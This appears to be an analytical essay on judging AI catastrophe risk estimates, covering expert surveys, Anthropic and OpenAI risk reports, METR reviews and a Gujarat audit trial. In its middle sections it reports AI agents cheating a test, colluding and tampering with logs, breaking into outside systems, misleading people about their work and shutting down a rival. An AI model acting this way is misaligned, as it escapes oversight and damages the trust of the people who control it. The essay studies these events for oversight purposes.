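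*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) fully describes MIT's Delphi study, which ran from September to November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the panellists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how bad they expected it to be by late 2030. The levels covered ten kinds of harm. Catastrophic harms included more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, the global collapse of democracy, and a total surveillance state.

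The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave the medians of 2% and 10% for an AI catastrophe by 2100. The panel answers a new set of questions every month or two. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at think tanks. Wave 9 ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026.

| Survey | Who answered | Response rate | What they judged | Result |
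|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 published AI researchers | 15% | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no end date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 1,580 published AI researchers | 10% | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Field, 2025 | 111 AI researchers, engineers and students | 10% | Nine statements about AI safety | 43% think catastrophic risks overstated |
| MIT Delphi, 2025 | 272 AI risk specialists | 20% of 826 direct invitations, unknown for the rest | Catastrophic harm by late 2030, for each of 24 risks | Mean of 10% or more for 18 risks |
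| LEAP wave 9, 2026 | Standing panel of experts | Not in the published summary | An AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | Median 62% |

### The Delphi panel and LEAP compared

The Delphi panel's highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the probability that at least one of the 24 risks would reach catastrophe. That probability would be 85% (1 − 0.9^18) if 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance, but only 21.5% if the catastrophes overlapped completely.

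LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. If one happens, they gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance of any such event by 2031. The Delphi panel gave a higher probability for a single kind of risk by 2030, even though its threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher.

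To compare the two panels at the same number of deaths, we can estimate what LEAP's experts would have said about a million. They put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Suppose that the probability falls by the same factor each time the number of deaths rises tenfold. On that scale, a million deaths is about 60% of the way from 50 to 800 million, so with rapid progress

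P(a million deaths) = 16% × (1% / 16%)^0.6 = 3%

and with slow progress it is 0.7%. (LEAP's 16% includes events that cause only financial damage, so both results are probably too high.)

Another difference between the two panels is that LEAP reported medians, while the Delphi study reported means, which a few very high answers can raise. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the mean was 1.8 times the median. If the Delphi answers were equally skewed, a mean of 21.5% would correspond to a median of about 12%.

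| Adjustment | Delphi panel, highest single risk | LEAP, any AI event |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 21.5% by 2030 | 62% by 2050 |
| Similar period | 21.5% | 16% |
| A million deaths | 21.5% | 0.7–3% |
| Medians | About 12% | 0.7–3% |

The Delphi figure is still 4 to 18 times LEAP's. Some of that gap probably comes from harms other than deaths, because a panellist who expected an authoritarian takeover of the world's democracies could call it catastrophic even if few people died.

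Financial losses may matter even more, since they can build up gradually without any single disaster. In a pilot test, Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion because some AI risks already cost more than $10 billion each year. The new threshold could also be reached. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the FBI received reports of nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. LEAP's median forecasts, with missing years interpolated linearly, total about $171 billion for 2026 to 2030 if AI progress is slow and $242 billion if it is rapid. If AI caused 58% of the losses in the slow case, or 41% in the rapid one, its share of reported cybercrime losses in one country would reach the Delphi study's "catastrophic" level.

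At least one panellist added up losses in this way. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* quotes a comment that if 200 graphic designers earning $50,000 each lost a year's work to AI, the damage would exceed $1 million, the threshold for "substantial" harm. By the same reasoning, two million such workers losing a year's pay would be a catastrophe. LEAP's question was about an event, so its experts had less reason to count gradual losses.

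Nobody can tell how much of the remaining gap comes from these definitions, because the Delphi study did not record which kind of harm each panellist had in mind. The rest may come from the choice of panellists. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried, and that forecasters with a proven record often give lower probabilities to extreme outcomes. But LEAP's superforecasters gave the smaller event a 70% chance, more than its experts did. Asking the same people both studies' questions could show how much of the gap comes from the definitions and how much from the choice of panellists.

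Until they do, an official should be wary of using the Delphi panel's 10% figures in a rule about "intolerable" risk. Saeri and colleagues cite two American dam-safety guidelines for that term. A dam failure is a single event with a death toll, whereas the panel's catastrophes include lost wages and the decay of democratic norms. Saeri and colleagues also describe 10% as a reference level for comparing the risks, and say that small changes to the definitions could move a risk above or below it.

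### Who enters the field and who replies

A survey of AI experts only reaches people who chose to work on AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. People who expected AI to achieve little would mostly have chosen other careers. This probably makes forecasts of AI progress too fast, but it could bias estimates of risk in either direction. Experts who expect very powerful AI have more reason to fear it, which would raise the estimates. But some people may fear it enough to refuse to build it, and the estimates would be lower if the survey missed them.

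The people who stay at AI companies may therefore differ from those who leave. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and said he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the danger. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. A survey of current staff would include Nanda but not Ladish. (The interviewers, from the non-profit Palisade Research, admit that their own sample is unrepresentative, since they used personal contacts and included many members of safety teams.)

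Most researchers who receive a survey ignore it. When only 10% respond, the replies alone leave the views of the whole invited group very uncertain. In AI Impacts' 2024 round, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment. With a 10% response rate, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 5%, if none of those who ignored the survey would have given that answer, to about 95%, if all of them would have.

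Such extremes are unlikely, but a moderate bias would still matter. Suppose that researchers who hold this view were k times as likely to reply as the rest. The odds that an invited researcher holds it are then

(0.51 / 0.49) / k

If worried researchers were twice as likely to reply as others, the true share who are worried would be 34% instead of 51%. For the true share to be 10%, they would have to be more than nine times as likely to reply. Anyone who thinks hardly any AI researchers are worried has to assume a bias of about that size.

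AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by the survey's lead researcher, gives several reasons to doubt that the 2023 round mainly attracted people already worried about AI. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Only 10.3% of respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them had put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more, excluding them would have lowered the share of respondents who did so only from 51% to 45%. Women, about a tenth of those invited, replied at 66% of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate and gave higher estimates of the risk, so their lower response rate made the result slightly less alarming.

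The best evidence that worried volunteers did not produce the overall figure is that respondents who had thought about the subject little or not at all also gave a median of 5%. But this also makes the survey less useful as evidence about the risk itself, because the official can't assume that an answer comes from expertise when people who can't remember thinking about the question give the same one. AI Impacts claims only that the survey refutes the idea that nobody working in AI is worried and that the estimates are rough, and both claims seem right.

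The Delphi panel is more exposed to this bias. Of the 272 panellists, 163 had replied to direct invitations, and the rest came through a public form or targeted outreach, so nobody knows how many people saw the study and ignored it. Applicants needed experience or publications in AI risk or governance, which excluded most AI researchers who had never thought the subject worth their time. The panellists also rated only the risks they knew about, and specialists may overrate their own subject. Only 34 of them rated environmental harm, and they gave it a 12% chance of catastrophe even with practical safeguards, as high as for weapons and cyberattacks. They may have overrated the risk, or environmental harm may be harder to prevent.

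The Harvard study shows how much a self-selected group can differ from researchers. Before the event on existential risk from AI, the audience put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 50.5% on average, three times the researchers' mean in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives other possible reasons for the gap, including different question wording, the use of probability ranges instead of free answers, and two years of AI progress.

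### Loyalties and money

People may also answer as members of a group. Field found that opinions formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, thought catastrophic risks were overstated and believed people could always switch off a misbehaving system. The other expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation and wanted more caution. Some of these beliefs are logically connected, since a tool with no goals of its own has no reason to resist being switched off. But people who thought AGI (artificial general intelligence) was too far off to worry about also tended to hold the other reassuring views. That is harder to explain by logic, because when AGI arrives is a separate question from whether people could switch it off.

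Group identity would make both sides more extreme, so it would widen the range of answers without necessarily moving the median. Anonymous answers, as in the Delphi study, reduce the pressure to please colleagues, but they don't help if someone has come to believe the group's view.

The effect of funding is harder to judge. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the Delphi study and reviewed its design, and two of the bank's employees are among the authors, many of whom also served on the panel. Saeri and colleagues say that the bank did not influence the data or their interpretation, and the bank has no obvious interest in a high or low result. The Future of Life Institute, which organised a widely signed open letter on AI safety in 2023, supported a survey of national security professionals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most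 respondents thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe had reached or passed the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. Even if everyone answers honestly, a funder can influence what the public hears by paying for one question instead of another. To measure a funder's effect on the answers, someone would have to compare surveys that asked the same question for different funders, as in Goldman's example of cancer drugs.

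An AI company benefits if customers believe that its product is safe and if investors believe that it is powerful, so a warning about a model's dangerous abilities can also be an advertisement. In Field's survey, people in industry agreed slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks were overstated, with averages of 3.57 and 3.27 on a five-point scale. This is consistent with people in industry playing risks down, but fewer than 20 of them answered. On capabilities, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of claims by the heads of AI companies that superintelligence was imminent. The company heads may have been exaggerating, or they may have known more about unreleased models.

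It is hard to tell which from surveys, because they include few people from the leading companies. Nine of the Delphi panellists, or 4% of those who named an employer, worked at one. Portfolio reports that such researchers are probably under-represented in AI Impacts' sample too, because their employers publish less than they used to. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, another of Palisade's interviewees, told viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her, but she has also seen evidence that most survey respondents have not.

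### Errors inside individual estimates

A perfectly representative survey would still reflect the mistakes people make when they turn a vague belief into a number. AI Impacts has measured some of these mistakes by randomly assigning respondents different versions of a question. Any large difference in their answers must come from the question, because the groups are otherwise alike.

Experts' estimates of when machines will overtake people depend heavily on how the question is worded. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while others estimated the same for every occupation. An occupation is a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. In the 2024 round, however, respondents gave a 50% chance of machines reaching this point by 2042 for tasks and by 2098 for occupations. Grace and colleagues found a similar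 gap in 2023 and could not explain it. People who answered about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have reminded them of practical obstacles.

Forecasts also depend on the form in which respondents give them. In 2023, some respondents gave the year by which they thought machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do every task, and others gave the probability that machines would be able to do so by certain fixed years. The first group's answers put the 50% chance 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. An official who needs ten years to prepare a law might start now if the figure is 17 years but wait if it is 34.

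The answers to the questions about extinction look more stable. All three versions in 2023 had medians of 5% or 10%, even though one asked only about the next hundred years and another set no date. But the versions asked respondents to estimate different things, always as a percentage, so comparing them could not reveal an effect of format like the one seen in the public, whose answers were about a million times lower when given as odds. Someone who thinks a disaster is possible but very unlikely may write 5% because it feels like a small number.

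Survey questions answered in words instead of numbers avoid false precision, but the answers are as hard to interpret as a company's rating of "low". Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. About 30% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible.

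Experts are also unsure of their own forecasts, which a median doesn't show. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between LEAP's experts accounted for only about half of the variation in their forecasts. The other half came from the uncertainty each expert expressed individually. An official should ask a panel for the range each member considers plausible, as well as for the median.

### Who counts as an expert

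Some critics argue that AI researchers are the wrong people to ask about catastrophe. Grace and colleagues partly agree, because their respondents are experts in AI research but may lack forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect AI development. Machine-learning researchers are best placed to answer one of the three questions that divide experts on loss of control, which is what future systems will be able to do. They know less about where companies and governments will deploy those systems, and many have never studied whether the systems would tend to resist control.

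Field's results support this last point. Among all respondents, 33% had at most heard of the alignment problem, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. The figure was 63% for instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival, because these help with almost any goal. (The paper's summary says that 21% had heard of the idea, which doesn't fit the detailed results, so the exact share is uncertain.) By comparison, everyone knew something about machine-learning algorithms.

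The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field concludes that better explanations of AI safety should start with these concepts. Ignorance may make surveys too reassuring, but the same pattern would appear if people who are already worried read more about safety because they have more reason to. AI Impacts' much larger survey found the same median among people who had given the subject little thought as among all respondents. Unfamiliarity is a good reason to give a researcher's reassurance less weight, but it is weak evidence that the true risk is higher.

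Asking safety researchers instead creates a different problem, because most people who devote their careers to a danger believed in it beforehand. In Field's sample, for example, safety researchers averaged 1.29 on the claim that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, where 1 meant strong disagreement, while academics averaged 2.93. The sample also included about ten safety researchers at most, mainly from a single fellowship in Cambridge, so they are unlikely to have formed their views independently.

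Self-selection does not show that safety researchers are mistaken. Cancer specialists also chose their field because they thought the disease was important, and patients still consult them. But cancer specialists can correct an exaggerated fear by seeing which patients recover, and safety researchers have no AI catastrophes to learn from in this way. An official can therefore give less weight to how worried safety researchers are and still take their arguments seriously, particularly arguments that describe something a test could detect. The researchers may need help designing that test, since Field found them slightly less familiar with standard machine learning than their colleagues.

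The people who have studied the risk most closely were thus often worried about it already, and many people who weren't worried have never studied it. An agency could look for people who came to the subject for other reasons, such as civil servants assigned to it or insurance staff asked to price the risk. It could record their estimates before they started and again after a year of work. If most of the estimates moved in the same direction, that would be better evidence of how strong the arguments are than another survey of people who had already chosen a side.

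## AI developers' risk reports, compared with later incidents

AI companies have evidence about their models that most surveyed experts have never seen. They train the models, run tests that outsiders cannot repeat, and use some unreleased models internally. Anthropic and OpenAI publish part of this evidence in risk reports and in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. In 2026 some of the models they had assessed broke into other organisations' computers, so an official can now compare a few of the companies' claims with what their models did.

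### How a company reaches a rating

A company starts with a threat model, a description of how its AI might cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's August 2026 report has three: misalignment in high-stakes settings, the automation of research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Staff test whether a model has the abilities each threat would require and whether it tends to misuse them. They describe the safeguards, such as software that monitors what the model does inside the company. They also compare the model's abilities with a threshold, a level at which the company's policy calls for stronger safeguards. The overall rating is the company's judgement of the risk that remains.

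The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's policy calls for a risk report every three to six months, which should include the evidence, the safeguards and a review of past decisions. He points out that Anthropic can rewrite the policy whenever it likes, so readers have to trust the company to keep to it. Before the August report, Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons. It may have had good reasons, but a model below a new threshold might not have been below the old one.

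OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out a similar process, designed partly to comply with Californian and EU law. It applies to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally. The concern with the internal models is that they might get around human oversight.

### The ratings of Opus 5 and Opus 5.5

Anthropic rated the misalignment risk from Claude Opus 5 as "very low" in July 2026, and the risk from Opus 5.5 as "low" in September. Anthropic reassessed its most capable models in the interim, so the change in rating doesn't measure a difference between the two models.

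Anthropic rated the risk of Opus 5 largely by comparing it with an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, whose risk it had already called very low. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying tendencies. Anthropic had similarly left Opus 4.8's rating unchanged from those of two earlier models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, according to thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.8*. Such comparisons are reasonable if the new model is no more capable, but they make every later assessment depend on the first one being right. A mistake about Mythos Preview would carry over to Opus 4.8 even if staff tested Opus 4.8 correctly.

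A company also has to decide what a model's failure on a test means. *Claude Opus 5*, a post on the blog thezvi, discusses a 24-hour study costing $10,000 in which the model did nothing for eight hours. The blogger objects that a competent user would have noticed and tried again, so the failure is weak evidence of what the model could do for someone determined to misuse it.

On August 14 Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", based on Mythos 5 and an unreleased model it calls Model 2. The Japanese technology site ITmedia describes some of the reasons in *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. In tests meant to provoke bad behaviour, Mythos 5 misled people about the quality of its work and tried to get around the limits of its test environment. When several agents competed in a shared workspace, it shut down a rival. Cybersecurity test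 results also contributed to the change.

The August report gives the argument for the "low" rating for Opus 5.5. The table lists the argument's main steps and separates what Anthropic could measure from what it had to judge.

| Step | Anthropic's claim | What it could measure | What it had to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | It has considered enough routes to catastrophe | Very little | Whether it has missed a route |
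| Hidden abilities | Strong covert abilities are unlikely | Performance in tests | Whether the model was holding back |
| Known misalignment | Expected harm is low | How often the model misbehaves | How much harm that could lead to |
| Unknown misalignment in all settings | Very unlikely in a severe form | Behaviour in tests and results of training experiments | Whether behaviour in tests predicts behaviour elsewhere |
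| Unknown misalignment in some settings | Expected harm is low | Behaviour in the settings it tried | What happens in the others |
| Safeguards | Likely to prevent harm in most cases | How much the monitoring software catches | Whether a model could learn to avoid it |
| Overall rating | Low | Nothing further | How the other steps combine |

The safeguards are weakest against the worst kind of misalignment. If a model were misaligned in all settings and nobody knew, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose "very unlikely" means a probability of 1% to 10%, and "somewhat likely" means 55% to 75%. The chance that such a model exists and the safeguards fail is then between

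1% × 25% = 0.25%

and

10% × 45% = 4.5%

These are upper limits on the risk by this route, since the model would also have to attempt something catastrophic and be able to carry it out. In the earlier example, outside tests were worth paying for if the risk was above 1%. Anthropic's wording could describe a risk above or below 1%, so the official would have to ask the company what range it has in mind.

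Anthropic also asked Claude to review the assessment. Claude might catch errors in the reasoning, but its opinion is weak evidence about whether it is hiding something.

Anthropic's risk report includes admissions that the company had reason to leave out. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several, including that Anthropic had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and that agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions. These admissions make the rest of the report more believable, but they also weaken its claim about safeguards, because monitoring can't stop agents it doesn't cover.

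### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state that, apart from the redactions marked in the text, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

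According to Greenblatt's summary in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately communicated through an unsanctioned message board. News reports differ on the number, and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) refers to thousands. Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept their cheating, including by trying to tamper with logs.

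OpenAI had foreseen this type of danger in the framework it published in May, which includes the risk that models will get around oversight, even inside the company. METR had argued earlier, in a January 2025 post listed in its *Updates*, that models can be dangerous before release and that testing them just before release doesn't manage the risk adequately. But a framework only describes how a company will assess its models. It doesn't estimate the probability that a group of agents will escape from a test, so the incident can't show that an estimate was too low.

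The attempts to tamper with logs affect how far anyone can rely on later reports, because any claim that a model attempted no sabotage depends on trusting the logs. In October METR argued that AI systems may cover up their misbehaviour and that companies should protect the tools they use to observe those systems as carefully as anything security-critical. Later that month it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities. A similar three-week exercise at Anthropic had found several in March.

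### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. It had searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model gained unauthorised access, four of them affecting the same organisation. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but an outside partner had set up the tests incorrectly and they did have internet access. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on released models.

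The behaviour appeared in six of the 141,006 runs searched, or about one in 23,500. That figure may be much too low as an estimate of how often a model attacks real systems when it gets the chance. The search covered runs in which Anthropic thought a model could have reached the internet, and far fewer runs may have given a model the chance to attack.

One of the models was Opus 4.7, whose risk Anthropic had rated as very low, though higher than that of models before Mythos Preview. The breaches did not contradict that rating, because it concerned catastrophes and the damage was far smaller. They also fell partly outside Anthropic's analysis, since hacking is not one of its three main threat models. But the August report lists isolating models during tests among the measures that prevent harm, and the isolation failed in these tests. The rating could still be right, but one of the safeguards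 behind it is less dependable than it appeared.

People disagree about whether the breaches were evidence of misalignment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post on the blog thezvi, reproduces criticism by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, of a letter Anthropic sent to Congress. In the letter, Anthropic wrote that the breaches were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later walked back this claim, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that it could have handled the matter better.

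The letter's argument has some merit, because a model that believes it is in a simulation has not chosen to harm anyone real. But if a model's attacks are weak evidence about its goals because it thought nothing was at stake, then so is its restraint in other simulated tests, and Anthropic's safety argument depends on such tests.

A separate incident is harder to attribute to a mistake in the setup. On August 4 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. The model was again running without its cybersecurity safeguards, so customers would not have used it in quite that form.

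### The incident that Anthropic missed

In August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. They recorded a fourth breach, by an early version of Opus 4.6. The breach had happened in January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

In March, Anthropic gave METR a report rating the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the rating, partly because people had used the model for weeks without a major incident, but found some of the supporting claims weak. Neither organisation knew that an early version of the model had already broken into a real system. The breach happened in a test, so METR may still have been right about customers' use, but the absence of known major incidents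 was weaker evidence than it seemed.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents and no others as severe.

Finding all four incidents is a useful check, but four cases are too few to show that the search is thorough. A search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance (0.47⁴) of catching all four, so the result is good evidence only that the search catches about half or more. Even this is generous, because Anthropic already knew what the four incidents looked like and all of them came from the same partner's tests. A different kind of incident might be harder to find. The conclusion that there were no others also depends on trusting Claude, which took part in the search.

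### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR published four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between March and November 2026.

| Review | Anthropic's conclusion | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| March | Risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | Agreed, but found parts of the argument weak |
| May | Catastrophic risk from automated research is very low | The report did not adequately support this |
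| October | Misalignment risk is low | Agreed, but questioned the method |
| November | Risk from automated research is low, and models are below the threshold | Agreed that the risk was low, but thought models might have crossed the threshold |

METR objected every time, mostly to Anthropic's arguments and seldom to its conclusions. In its May review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR rejected the argument that automated research posed very little risk. Its objection was that Anthropic's report alone gave readers too little reason to believe the conclusion, not that the risk was high. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response, so the review may have improved the analysis as well as assessed it.

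The November review came out of an 11-week investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its public report in August, the company had put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. Webull, an investment platform that carries company news, reported that Anthropic had also become less confident that its models were below the threshold, because they had begun to do so well on its tests that the scores no longer showed improvements.

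METR could also read the private version of the report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed. In private, Anthropic's best estimate of the speed-up was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. "Less than two" accurately described that figure, but a reader could equally have taken it to mean 1.2. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

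METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). A company can therefore assess the risk correctly but misjudge whether its models have crossed the threshold. Misjudging the threshold may matter more to an official than misjudging the risk, because crossing it is meant to trigger stronger safeguards before the risk becomes high.

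METR's other estimates are also uncertain. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Employees using the most capable internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive. These figures could both be right. If AI speeds up a share f of the work twelvefold and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process goes faster by a factor of

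1 / [(1 − f) + f/12]

which is 1.9 when f is about 52%. The employees may also have overestimated, since METR collected their answers through interviews and informal polls. The benchmark scores are better evidence.

METR doesn't seem to have been looking for a rapid speed-up. According to thezvi, its team had not expected a substantial one, and Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in the Hugging Face investigation, had predicted a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. People who are surprised by their own conclusion are less likely to have reached it because of what they hoped or feared.

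Outsiders can check little of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risk.

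### Decisions that went against a company's interest

Companies have also acted on bad test results. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Reuters reported in September, citing The Wall Street Journal, that the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

OpenAI's tests led it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, so passing them is at least some evidence of safety. If an AI company's tests never stopped a release, passing them would mean as little as the drug companies' favourable reports in Goldman's example. How strong the evidence from OpenAI's tests is depends on how many unsafe models they let through, which we can't estimate from one shelved release. OpenAI also made that decision after the Hugging Face incident, when it had more reason to be cautious than a year earlier.

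Anthropic raised its own rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and disclosed the breach that it had missed. It had also warned that the risk was growing, writing in its report on Mythos Preview that it would need to make faster progress on safeguards to keep the risk low. The later rating change was in line with that warning.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and resigned in the autumn, gave a less favourable account. He said that AI companies were not nearly careful enough and blamed their culture. thezvi agrees in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, but thinks that the system card for GPT-6 Astra, for which Robinson was the lead writer, made serious problems clear to careful readers. If so, the official has more reason to doubt how OpenAI acts after publishing its reports than to doubt the reports themselves.

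OpenAI also called in September for mandatory national safety rules, which could require a safety case for each model. A safety case covers deployment only "in a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), so one for selling Opus 4.6 to customers would not have covered the January breach, which happened in a test before the model went on sale, with the safeguards off. To cover the 2026 incidents, a rule would have to apply to companies' own testing and internal use as well as to releases.

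### What the ratings can and cannot show

Between October 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from its models "low" or "very low" at least nine times, and no catastrophe followed. By the calculation used for reactors, that record rules out only a risk above about 28% per model, which is far higher than Anthropic claimed. The record can't show whether the risk was 1% or 0.01%, and it is even weaker evidence about the next model, which will probably be more capable.

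The smaller claims in a risk report are much easier to check than the larger ones. Within a year, outsiders could see that isolation had failed in several tests, that a search for incidents had missed one, and that people who attacked the monitoring software had found ways past it. These failures are reasons to give less weight to the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's arguments, but they provide little evidence about whether the models have dangerous goals.

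The public record of incidents also depends on how hard each company looks for them. Anthropic found its fourth breach because it was gathering transcripts for METR, and it then searched hundreds of millions more. A company that searched less would have fewer incidents to report, so an official who ranked companies by known incidents could favour the least careful one.

The companies are also changing their tests. In November, Anthropic wrote in its advice on designing safety tests that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company had temporarily stopped many tests that give models internet access and had begun to monitor some of the others as they ran. Both steps should make breaches less common, so if Anthropic reports fewer in 2027, an official will need to know how many tests it ran with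 internet access before concluding that its models have become safer.

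## Checking the analysts and revising reliance on them

An official who doubts a developer's risk report can ask an outside evaluator to check it, but she then relies on the evaluator. If the developer can choose, pay and dismiss the evaluator, the check may add little, as happened with some laboratories under the Common Criteria. Economists have tested in an experiment whether a different arrangement makes evaluators more honest.

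### The Gujarat trial

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in its smoke and wastewater.

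The rules already included safeguards. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, which for most of them was less than the visits and laboratory tests should have cost, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

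The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two regions, and the researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, whom the plant had to accept. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a common pool, which was enough to cover the work. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within about two weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

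Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Those auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher readings at the plants in the new system, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest firms.

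About six months after the last audit, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They faced the greatest risk from an accurate report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

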